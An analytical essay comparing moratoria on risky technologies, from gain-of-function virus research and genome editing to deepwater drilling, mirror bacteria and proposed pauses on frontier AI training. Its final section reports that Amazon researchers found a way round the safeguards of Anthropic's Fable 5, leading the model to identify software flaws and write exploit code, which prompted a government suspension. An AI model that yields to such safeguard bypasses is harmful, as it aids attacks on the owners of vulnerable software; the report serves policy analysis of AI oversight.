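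The review should have taken a year but took more than three. NIH commissioned a risk assessment of about 1,000 pages, and the NSABB used it to write recommendations, which it finished in May 2016. The White House issued guidance based on them in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services then had to turn the guidance into its own rules. Each body waited for the one before it, a presidential election came in between, and none of the delay was due to laboratory repairs.

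NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, 38 months after it began. Proposals to make such viruses more dangerous would now get an extra review before a funding decision, according to The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts six years of debate before these rules, starting from the ferret experiments rather than the 2014 lapses.

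The same summer's accidents prompted both the CDC's moratorium and the funding pause. The moratorium began to end within weeks because a laboratory could correct its procedures and show an inspector that it had. The funding pause ended only when officials finished a policy, since there was no faulty procedure to correct. The prediction that pauses after accidents end soon after the repair therefore holds only if the pause covers whatever failed.

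### An order about an accident that may not have happened

On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order's stated reasons were that such research could cause widespread deaths and economic damage, that the previous administration had overseen it too loosely, and that NIH had funded research in China and other countries where the United States had little oversight.

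The COVID-19 pandemic prompted much of this. At the signing, NIH's new director, Jay Bhattacharya, warned that pathogens from such research might leak by accident and cause a pandemic. He and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had argued that such research created the COVID-19 virus in Wuhan. Others think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals as the source, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), Huxiu's translation of a report in *Science*.

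This makes the order hard to classify. The alleged accident has a specific place and a rough date, but people disagree about whether it occurred. The order is an incident-triggered moratorium that came more than five years late if the virus escaped from a laboratory, and an anticipatory one if the virus came from animals.

A disputed accident should also change people's views by more varied amounts than an acknowledged one. In the earlier reactor example, an observer gave the higher accident rate a probability of 38% after a period without an accident and 93% after one accident. Suppose an observer cannot tell whether an accident happened and, having weighed all the evidence, thinks it 50% likely. That observer should give the higher rate a probability of about 65%, the average of the two figures. Someone 90% sure of an accident would reach about 87%, and someone 10% sure only about 44%.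 The numbers are invented and describe reactors rather than viruses, but two people who disagree only about whether an accident happened in Wuhan could reasonably disagree about a pause.

### Who decided what was dangerous

The order stopped a 2024 government oversight policy the day before it was due to take effect. Universities had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The White House science office had 120 days, until early September, to revise or replace the policy. It missed that deadline (Reason, 2025), and the new policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

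The suspensions came before the policy. On 18 June 2025, NIH announced that it would end support for projects meeting the order's definition if they were in "countries of concern" or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest (NIH 2025). It then had to identify the projects that met the definition.

Staff at NIAID, which is part of NIH, listed projects that might qualify for the pause, then narrowed the list to those they judged truly dangerous. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, overruled them and ordered the full list paused. In its account, reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH calls the staff's assessment inappropriate.

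The longer list included much research that few people had associated with pandemics. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them related to tuberculosis. Memoli had flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists do not usually expect it to cause an explosive epidemic. Some of the other suspended projects studied antibodies and did not use the pathogens directly, according to Huxiu.

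On 29 July 2025, the American Society for Microbiology wrote to Bhattacharya on behalf of 40 organisations, objecting that the suspensions made the country more vulnerable to infectious disease (ASM, 2025). Critics on the other side complained that NIH was still paying for risky work on viruses. Both complaints could be right, since a vague definition can cover safe projects while missing dangerous ones.

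### A suspension followed by a ban

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research with any of seven kinds of result if that result could seriously harm society. These include making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatments or vaccines, and recreating an extinct one. The policy has no list of pathogens, so it can apply to almost any microbe. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called it the first explicit prohibition of such research.

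Work that might produce one of these results, but is not clearly meant to, can still get federal money after a single independent board reviews it. Under the 2017 rules, the department that paid for the research also reviewed it.

The policy also makes breaches easier to detect and punishes them more heavily than the earlier pauses did. Researchers must state in writing whether a proposal falls under the definitions, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. A researcher whose project unexpectedly becomes dangerous has to stop and report it within 24 hours. Penalties include the loss of current funding and a ban of up to five years on new federal life-sciences funding.

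Federal oversight still doesn't cover most private work. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must report dangerous experiments paid for by others, but those with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. According to a footnote, stopping all such research would require legislation.

Lipsitch had cautiously welcomed the 2025 order. When he saw the policy, he said it could be applied in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. His criticism deserves more weight than most because he had wanted stricter rules for years.

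The new policy did not release the suspended projects, and 40 were still paused in September 2026. NIH will lift the suspension when agencies have issued their guidance and the review board exists, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy's deadlines for the board and the guidance fell in October and November, but another passage allows 180 days for the guidance, which end in January 2027.

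The government has also carried out a separate part of the order. On 5 November 2026, it released rules for screening purchases of synthetic DNA, which replace a 2024 framework, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The rules will eventually require recipients of federal life-science funding to buy it from suppliers that meet federal screening standards.

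### Accident, funding or the earlier pause

| | 2012 pause | 2014 funding pause | 2025 suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Two successful experiments | Three laboratory lapses | Fear of a pandemic, and a disputed accident |
| Who began it | 39 researchers | US government | US president |
| Work covered | Making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals | Making influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous; 21 projects, ten later exempted | Enhancing any pathogen; about 40 projects |
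| Compliance | No known breach, no inspection | Funder controlled new money; voluntary for existing grants and private work | Funder suspended the awards; private work not covered |
| Planned length | 60 days | About a year | Until a new policy, due in 120 days |
| Actual length | 369 days | 38 months | Over a year, and still in force in September 2026 |
| What followed | Federal rules for H5N1 funding | Extra review of proposals | Ban on federal funding |

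The pauses became broader, and among those that have ended, the later ones lasted longer. Three explanations are plausible, and each accounts for a different part of the change.

The 2014 lapses best explain the timing of the second pause. After the researchers ended their own pause in January 2013, the government let enhancement experiments continue under its new rules for almost 21 months, despite criticism. It stopped the funding 98 days after the CDC disclosed the flu lapse. But there is no sign that the accidents made researchers more willing to stop. Thirty-nine of them had volunteered to pause in 2012 without an accident, while in 2014 several prominent virologists defended the work and no comparable group offered to pause. The 2025 order shows that a government can also impose a broad suspension without an accident that everyone agrees happened.

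Control of funding explains the length of the pauses much better. Within nine months, Fouchier and Kawaoka were arguing for an end to the 2012 pause, and they could end it because they had started it. Many researchers also wanted the 2014 pause to end, but they had to wait for officials. Funding also explains why compliance is easier to establish after 2012, at least for contracts and new grants, since NIH knows what it pays for. Control of funding cannot explain why the government acted when it did. NIH had helped fund the ferret experiments and had the same power in 2012, but its leaders praised the researchers instead of using it.

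The weakness of the 2012 pause probably mattered as well. It ended without agreement on whether anyone should do such experiments, and the rules that followed dealt mainly with H5N1. It also left behind organised critics and an advisory board that knew the subject, so the government had a proposal ready when the lapses occurred, as Kingdon would expect. But no similar country went through the lapses without a voluntary pause first, so nobody can say how much the pause contributed.

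Rules made through funding policy are also easy to replace. The 2017 review system remained official policy for more than eight years, until the July 2026 policy replaced it. The 2024 policy followed years of consultation but never took effect. Stopping it did not require a vote in Congress, and a later president could end the 2026 ban without one too.

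## Comparisons across many moratoria

In pathogen research, the trigger, the breadth of the pause and control over funding changed together. Comparing moratoria across many fields might separate their effects, but few people have tried. When Herzog and Parson published their comparison in 2016, they knew of no earlier study that used more than two cases.

### Twelve moratoria sorted by purpose

Herzog and Parson studied past moratoria to learn how one might work for climate engineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to offset global warming. They had counted eighteen proposals for such a moratorium. They chose twelve enacted moratoria since about 1950 that had stopped a well-defined activity, that at least some supporters had meant to be temporary, and that had attracted serious debate and enough scholarship to draw on. Seven came from diplomacy and five from science, all of those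 in biology.

Seven of the twelve fit one of their three types cleanly:

| Type | Purpose | Clear examples | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Gain time to assess an uncertain danger and develop controls | Recombinant DNA, dangerous virus research | Often support it or start it |
| Principled conflict | Win a partial victory over an activity that opponents think wrong in itself | Fetal research | Never expected to support it |
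| Bargaining | Stop provocative acts while the parties negotiate | Antarctic territorial claims, nuclear testing, oil near the US–Mexican sea boundary, certain trade complaints | Adopt it themselves |

The other five have mixed purposes, and two of them show how much the purpose affects when a moratorium ends. In 1983 the countries in the London Convention, a treaty on dumping waste at sea, adopted a voluntary moratorium on dumping radioactive material while experts assessed the risk. The experts reached no conclusion about low-level waste, and a second panel found no evidence of significant harm. The countries banned dumping anyway in 1993, after years of political pressure. The moratorium on commercial whaling, in force since 1986, continued even though the whaling commission's own scientists found in 1990 that some stocks could sustain hunting.

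Reassuring evidence did much more to relax the recombinant DNA rules, because most supporters of the rules were worried about the risk and did not object to the research in principle. Anyone predicting how long a moratorium will last should therefore ask what its supporters would accept as a reason to end it.

Insider support also matters because insiders can get one another to stop, but the result will not last unless outsiders trust the process too. Researchers started both the DNA pause and the 2012 bird flu pause. Herzog and Parson judge the DNA pause highly effective. They think the bird flu pause favoured the researchers so heavily that it increased outside opposition and, together with the laboratory lapses, led to the broader government pause of 2014.

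Governments can comply voluntarily too, though their record is mixed. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped nuclear tests in 1958 and resumed them in 1961 as relations worsened. The moratoria that several countries declared separately in the 1990s have held up better, even though the treaty meant to replace them has never entered into force. France broke its own in 1995 but soon restored it after international protests. Compliance was worse with the moratorium on dumping radioactive waste at sea, which the Soviet Union routinely violated and Russia openly violated in October 1993. This is probably partly because a nuclear explosion is much harder to hide than a ship emptying its tanks.

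Herzog and Parson built their types from the same twelve cases that illustrate them, so the good fit between types and cases does not test the theory. They also did not sort the cases by trigger. Only the virus research case clearly includes an accident. Protests over a radiation leak contributed to the Soviet test moratorium of 1991, and the mad cow crisis had weakened European trust in the food industry before governments blocked genetically modified crops. Whaling fits neither kind of trigger, because ordinary hunting had already depleted the whales. We therefore cannot tell from the twelve cases whether accidents produce better moratoria.

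### Accidents that led to treaties

Accidents appear more often in the history of international agreements. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and the Soviet government admitted it only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted two conventions, one on early warning of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them. Three Mile Island had led to no treaty, and Fukushima, which has the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, led only to a non-binding action plan.

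These and similar cases suggest five conditions that make an agreement likelier after a shock:

1. A trusted international body with technical expertise already exists.
2. People can tell what caused the harm.
3. The harm crosses borders.
4. The interests of the most powerful countries and companies favour an agreement.
5. Somebody has a workable solution ready.

Chernobyl met all five conditions. Both Cold War blocs belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had recently published voluntary guidelines on warning and assistance that negotiators could turn into treaties. Three Mile Island caused no harm across a border, and the United States could fix the problems it revealed by changing its own rules.

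The ozone hole was environmental damage rather than an accident, and it led to a much stronger agreement. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had observed the damage. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in May 1985, two months after governments signed a general treaty on protecting the ozone layer. In 1986 DuPont, the largest CFC producer, dropped its opposition to international limits, and in September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFCs.

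The ozone case weakens the argument for the second condition, clear attribution. Governments signed the protocol about two weeks before the release of aircraft measurements that firmly linked the hole to chlorine. The cause was still partly in doubt when they acted, so clear attribution may help but not be necessary.

The conditions come from a few famous cases and overlap, so they are a rough guide at best. They also apply to agreements in general, including those that don't halt a technology. The Chernobyl conventions, for example, did not close any reactors. But the institution, the favourable interests and the ready solution can all exist before any accident, so a country may be able to reach an agreement without waiting for a disaster.

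### Technologies that nobody built

Governments and engineers have abandoned some technologies without an accident, a treaty or a declared pause. Maas's essay for Verfassungsblog notes that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons, and no nuclear-powered aircraft entered service. These cases show that decision-makers sometimes give up a promising technology before it has caused a disaster. They cannot show how well people obey a moratorium, because this kind of restraint, unlike a moratorium, has no planned end.

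Maas argues that such cases are easy to overlook because people remember the weapons that countries built and the arms-control agreements that failed, while weapons that were never built get little mention. Even historians who know about such a weapon may assume that it would never have worked and that nobody deliberately held back.

Researchers can also mistake it for restraint when a technology disappears because it was expensive or did not work well. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a view of petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but the batteries of the time were also poor. In an online comment, Maas put the list at about 160 candidate cases and said that many needed much more analysis.

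The essay identifies some features that seem to have helped countries hold back on their own: a long development path with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable along the way, a single institution in control, and public dislike of the technology. Maas finds these features weaker or absent in AI, where companies can sell each model while developing the next.

### Human cloning after Dolly

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. The experiment had not harmed any people, so the pause that followed was capability-triggered. Within ten days, according to Herzog and Parson, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning and asked privately funded researchers to stop voluntarily. The main biotechnology trade association agreed at once, and several scientific societies later adopted five-year moratoria.

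Clinton then proposed a five-year legal moratorium, which Congress never passed. In 1998 drug companies, medical organisations and research groups helped defeat a broader bill that would have made it a crime to create human embryos by the method used to clone Dolly the sheep, even for research. They argued that the voluntary moratoria were enough when combined with the Food and Drug Administration's claim that any attempt at human cloning needed its approval. Many other countries and several US states passed their own restrictions.

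Nobody is known to have cloned a child in the 29 years since. Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, claimed in December 2002 that a cloned baby had been born, but never produced evidence. Compliance has not been very demanding, because cloning mammals often fails and can produce unhealthy animals, and few people want a cloned child enough to accept those risks.

Herzog and Parson expected the calm over human cloning to end as the science advanced. In January 2018 a laboratory in Shanghai announced that it had cloned monkeys by the same basic method, but no comparable fight followed in Congress.

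### Heritable genome editing

The gene-editing tool CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen place, made it much easier to alter human embryos in ways that a resulting child could pass on. In April 2015, Chinese researchers reported the first edits to human embryos, using embryos that could not have become babies. That October, UNESCO's bioethics committee warned that heritable editing raised serious concerns, according to Technology Networks' *UNESCO Calls for Ban on “Editing” of Human DNA*.

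In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to edit embryos intended for pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society that the proposed use was appropriate. Laboratory research could continue. The statement applied to scientists and clinics everywhere, but the organisers had no power over them and did not call it a moratorium.

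The pause held for less than three years. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Several American scientists had known about his plans, but none had made them public. Their silence matters for any voluntary pause judged to have held because no breaches were reported, since colleagues may know about a breach and say nothing.

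A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Paul Berg, asked countries to adopt a global moratorium on all clinical uses of heritable genome editing for a fixed period. Cátedra UNESCO de Bioética's *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* reproduces the opening words of their call. Governments never jointly adopted the moratorium. In May 2025 three scientific societies for gene and cell therapy renewed the call, asking for ten years.

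The field had an anticipatory appeal in 2015 and further calls after a real breach. The breach led to stricter law in the country where it happened but not to the global moratorium, even though the children were evidence that someone would ignore a softer statement.

### Deepwater drilling after the 2010 spill

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and oil flowed from the well for 87 days. In late May the US Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to new drilling in more than 500 feet of water, which stopped work on 33 wells. Wells already producing oil could continue.

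Companies that served the rigs sued. On 22 June a federal judge in New Orleans blocked the moratorium, partly because the department had not explained why a failure on one rig justified stopping all the others. A government report had also wrongly implied that outside engineers had endorsed the halt. On 12 July the department issued a new order that explained the halt more fully and defined the drilling it covered by equipment instead of depth. By most accounts, deepwater drilling did not restart in the 20 days between the ruling and the new order, because companies expected another halt.

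The department lifted the moratorium on 12 October, seven weeks early, after issuing new safety rules. It approved no new permits for the affected type of well until 28 February 2011, and the industry called the gap a de facto moratorium. The halt therefore lasted four and a half months officially and nine months in practice. The safety rules lasted much longer, although later administrations loosened and tightened them.

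The case fits the prediction that a mature industry will face a narrow and fairly short moratorium. It also shows a legal weakness of moratoria that follow accidents. The government had clear evidence that one well had failed, but it still had to justify treating the others as dangerous.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of life's molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use almost only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and so might the viruses and predators that normally keep bacteria in check.

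According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), 38 scientists warned in *Science* in December 2024 that nobody should create mirror organisms, even ones with built-in containment, unless compelling evidence emerges that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This anticipatory moratorium has an unusually demanding condition, since it is hard to show that such an organism would be safe without making one.

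Nobody has broken the moratorium on mirror life, but nobody is able to make mirror life yet. WHO estimates that this ability is at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026) estimates ten to 30 years. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no group is known to be trying, although the European Union, the United States and China had funded such projects, some as recently as 2019.

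The best evidence of real restraint comes from people who changed their plans. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), several scientists who had worked towards mirror bacteria now agree that nobody should make them. But it also reports that mirror bacteria seem to offer few benefits, so little is lost by giving them up.

Mirror-image molecules could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but research on them also brings a mirror cell closer. The debate has therefore shifted to where scientists should stop. Some would draw the line at a mirror ribosome, the machinery that would let a mirror cell make its own proteins. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a meeting at which Gérard Escher, an adviser to the foundation, argued for narrow red lines of this kind over sweeping global frameworks.

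Two years after the warning, support for it consists mostly of statements. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026*, a newsletter in which biosecurity groups describe their own work, lists a British government commitment to work on the risks and quotes a joint statement by an American and a Chinese arms-control organisation that such organisms "should never be created". The joint statement omits the original appeal's condition, which makes it a call for a permanent ban.

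### Fourteen cases by trigger

The table combines these four cases with the main earlier ones and two from Herzog and Parson's set. Pauses marked "Capability" were triggered by a capability and count as anticipatory.

| Case | Trigger | Legal form | Compliance | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Feared harm | Voluntary appeal | No known breach, no inspection | 7 months |
| California reactors, 1976 | Feared harm | State law | Complete, with little demand to build | 50 years so far |
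| Radioactive dumping, 1983 | Feared harm | Voluntary resolution by countries | Soviet and Russian dumping | 10 years, then a ban |
| EU modified crops, 1999 | Feared harm | Undeclared block on approvals | Complete, approval required | Nearly 5 years, to the first new approval |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Feared harm | Voluntary appeal | Untested | 2 years so far |
| Human cloning, 1997 | Capability | US funding bar and voluntary pledges, with laws elsewhere | No verified breach | 29 years so far |
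| Bird flu research, 2012 | Capability | Voluntary pause | No known breach, no inspection | 369 days |
| Heritable genome editing, 2015 | Capability | Summit statement, with laws in some countries | Breached by 2018, three children | 11 years so far |
| US reactor licensing, 1979 | Accident | Regulator's policy | Complete, licence required | 11 to 17 months |
| Swiss reactors, 1990 | Accident abroad | Constitutional amendment | Complete, licence required | 10 years |
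| Deepwater drilling, 2010 | Accident | Government order | No known breach | 4.5 to 9 months |
| German reactors, 2011 | Accident abroad | Government orders, then a law | Complete, under legal challenge | 3 months, then permanent |
| Virus research funding, 2014 | Laboratory lapses | Funding pause | Controlled for new funding, unmeasured elsewhere | 38 months |
| Pathogen research funding, 2025 | Disputed | Presidential order | Controlled for federal funding | Over a year, in force in September 2026 |

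Another person could reasonably code several of these rows differently:

- **Virus research funding.** The 2014 lapses happened in other work, so someone who requires a failure in the paused activity itself would call this case anticipatory.
- **Radioactive dumping.** Russia's environment minister argued that Russia had broken no rule because the moratorium was voluntary and Russia had not joined it. On that view, the dumping shows a gap in coverage and no breach.
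- **Genome editing.** The 2015 statement is a moratorium in effect but not in name. Anyone who starts the clock with the 2019 call would have an incident-triggered proposal that governments never jointly adopted.
- **California reactors.** Someone could count this law as a ban, which would remove the longest anticipatory case.
- **Mirror bacteria.** Perfect compliance and no compliance to measure are both fair descriptions.

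### Trigger and legal form change together

Both cases with a known breach are anticipatory, but both also relied on voluntary compliance, so they are weak evidence that people obey anticipatory moratoria less. All five pauses that clearly followed an accident or lapse came from authorities that controlled licences, permits or money, while five of the eight anticipatory ones began as voluntary agreements or appeals. The table has no voluntary pause after an accident, so it cannot separate the effect of the accident from the effect of the authority.

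In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber suspended its road tests in every city and did not resume them until December. Toyota and the chipmaker Nvidia also paused, but Waymo, a leading competitor, kept testing. An accident can therefore lead some companies to pause voluntarily while others continue, although one episode is hardly enough to establish a pattern.

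There are also too few cases to show a difference in breach rates. Two of the eight anticipatory cases (25%) had a known breach. If pauses after accidents had the same true rate, the chance of seeing no breaches in five cases would be 0.75^5, or about 24%. Even without the problem of legal form, it would take eleven such cases with no breach to bring that chance below 5%.

Six moratoria ended after somebody finished a review or wrote new rules, and their durations overlap too much to show whether pauses last longer when they begin on hypothetical hazards or after accidents. The three anticipatory pauses lasted seven months (recombinant DNA), 12 months (bird flu) and nearly five years (EU modified crops). The three that followed accidents lasted four and a half months (drilling), 17 months (reactor licensing) and 38 months (virus research). Across all the cases, four of the eight anticipatory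 moratoria have lasted at least ten years, compared with one of the five that followed accidents, but that comparison is less fair because it includes pauses that did not end with a review or new rules.

### The calls that failed

A list of moratoria cannot show how often warnings or accidents lead to one, because it omits the warnings and accidents that did not. If 100 warnings led to five moratoria and 20 accidents led to another five, the list would contain equal numbers of each kind, even though 5% of warnings and 25% of accidents had led to a moratorium. The real numbers are unknown.

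The missing cases include accidents that led to no pause and appeals that people ignored. After Three Mile Island, Congress rejected a moratorium of its own on reactor permits. Herzog and Parson's twelve cases include none of the eighteen climate engineering proposals, because their study covered only enacted moratoria. They left out heritable genome editing for the same reason, though they named it as an important current example. The clearest breach by a scientist in the table occurred in that field two years later.

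The record also overrepresents famous moratoria, because scholars write about those that caused a public argument, while a quiet agreement between a few laboratories to wait six months may leave no trace. The recombinant DNA moratorium appears in almost every discussion partly because its participants wrote so much about it. Breaches are also easier to find in cases that journalists and historians have studied closely, so an obscure moratorium can look better obeyed than it was.

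A better dataset would start with a list of technologies and search each one's history for warnings, accidents and calls to stop, whether or not a pause followed. For each case it would record:

- the date and type of every trigger, including near misses that only insiders knew about
- who called for a pause, who adopted it and who could enforce it
- how many people or organisations it covered, and how many had been planning the suspended work
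- how anyone checked compliance, and whether someone could have concealed a breach
- the planned end date or condition, and the actual end
- how much money insiders had already committed
- which rules followed, and when governments relaxed or repealed them

Two people should code each case independently, and whoever codes the trigger should not know how the pause turned out. A coder who knows that a pause worked may be tempted to conclude that an accident prompted it.

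## Frontier AI: pauses based on forecasts and test results

One of the best-known failed calls for a moratorium concerned AI. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human existence, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

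More than 30,000 people eventually signed. According to The Decoder, the early signers included Elon Musk, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and three researchers from Google's sister company DeepMind. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, who could have ordered a pause, did not sign.

There is no record of any developer stopping. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, a model it later promoted as better than GPT-4. In July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* reports that companies kept accelerating and invested heavily in infrastructure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. But he also criticised the letter, and outsiders cannot tell whether a company has paused or is just between large training runs.

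### The appeals of 1974 and 2023

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | AI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Eleven scientists, several of whom did such work | A non-profit and signers mostly from outside the leading companies |
| What would stop | Two types of experiment | Training any model more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Who would have to stop | A small but growing number of laboratories | A handful of companies |
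| Money at stake | Mostly public grants, no products yet | Billions of dollars of private investment |
| Exit | Better knowledge of the hazards or adequate controls, with a meeting planned for early 1975 | At least six months, to develop shared safety protocols |

The small number of parties should have made the AI pause easier to organise. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) also stressed that the request was narrow and did not affect other AI research or products already on the market. But unlike the biologists of 1974, the companies it covered could not easily turn to other work. OpenAI had just taken a new investment from Microsoft, reportedly $10 billion, to build better models.

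The institute also did not define precisely what it wanted paused. The letter referred to systems "more powerful" than GPT-4 and the FAQs to models "larger" than GPT-4. A smaller model can be more powerful if its developer trains it better, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size. Two companies could therefore have disagreed in good faith about whether the pause covered them.

The conditions for ending the proposed pause were also less clear than they seemed. Six months was a minimum, and the protocols were supposed to make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In 2023 nobody had a way to show that a system met that standard, and no conference was scheduled to decide the question.

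The people making the request probably mattered as much as its terms. The scientists who signed the 1974 letter gave up experiments themselves and controlled materials that others needed. Most signatories of the AI letter had no training run to stop and nothing to withhold from anyone who ignored them.

### How a conditional commitment works

A developer that rejects a pause today can still promise to pause later if its models become dangerous. Such a conditional commitment has four steps:

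1. **Threshold.** The developer names a dangerous capability in advance. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, for example, covers a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without human help.
2. **Evaluation.** Staff or outside experts test whether a model has reached the threshold, or is close to it.
3. **Required safeguard.** A model that reaches the threshold needs a matching level of protection, such as filters against misuse or stronger security against theft.
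4. **Pause.** If the developer cannot provide that protection, it stops development or release until it can.

A promise to pause if a danger appears avoids the disagreement that an immediate pause provokes. Someone who thinks the danger is remote can agree to it because they don't expect to have to stop. But the developer makes the promise before it has to give anything up, and can rewrite it as its systems approach the threshold for pausing.

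By 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so higher scores were possible with existing practices.

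The frameworks were especially vague about pausing. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like this one, and often did not say who would decide. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, which may differ from what they do, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company has broken a promise they cannot interpret. California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation.

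Some frameworks also made a company's precautions depend on what its rivals did. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### Anthropic drops its unilateral pause

Anthropic had made the clearest promise to stop. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026.

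The promise had lasted two years and five months without causing any announced pause. However, Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to develop the stricter safeguards it applied in May 2025, mainly against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial left the answer unclear, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.
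- **Politics.** The US government had come to favour competitiveness and growth, and had made little progress on AI safety.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The highest levels might require protection against the best-equipped state hackers. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called this "currently not possible".

*Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reported that Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace. This collective-action problem is a serious argument against a long pause by one company, but it was just as foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Anthropic had since learned that its thresholds did little to persuade anyone else. It had hoped that reaching one would give it evidence to convince other companies and governments to act, but it reported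 that this mostly had not happened.

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also publishes safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. Strictly speaking, it withdrew the promise before any known case in which it had to keep it, but that makes little difference to anyone who had relied on it.

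### Two releases held back by the US government

The government imposed the first halts of 2026, on access to finished models. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable's safeguards, and on 12 June Amazon's chief executive told White House officials about it, according to PBS.

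That afternoon the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable the models for everyone because it could not reliably check customers' nationality.

The trigger was a test result showing that Amazon's method had led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had received no report of anyone using such a method to cause harm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same flaws and that every model Anthropic tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same code. If that is right, the result revealed a gap in Fable's safeguards but no new danger. However, Anthropic had an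 obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, and the government gave no details of its concern in its letter.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers got Fable back the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to future models.

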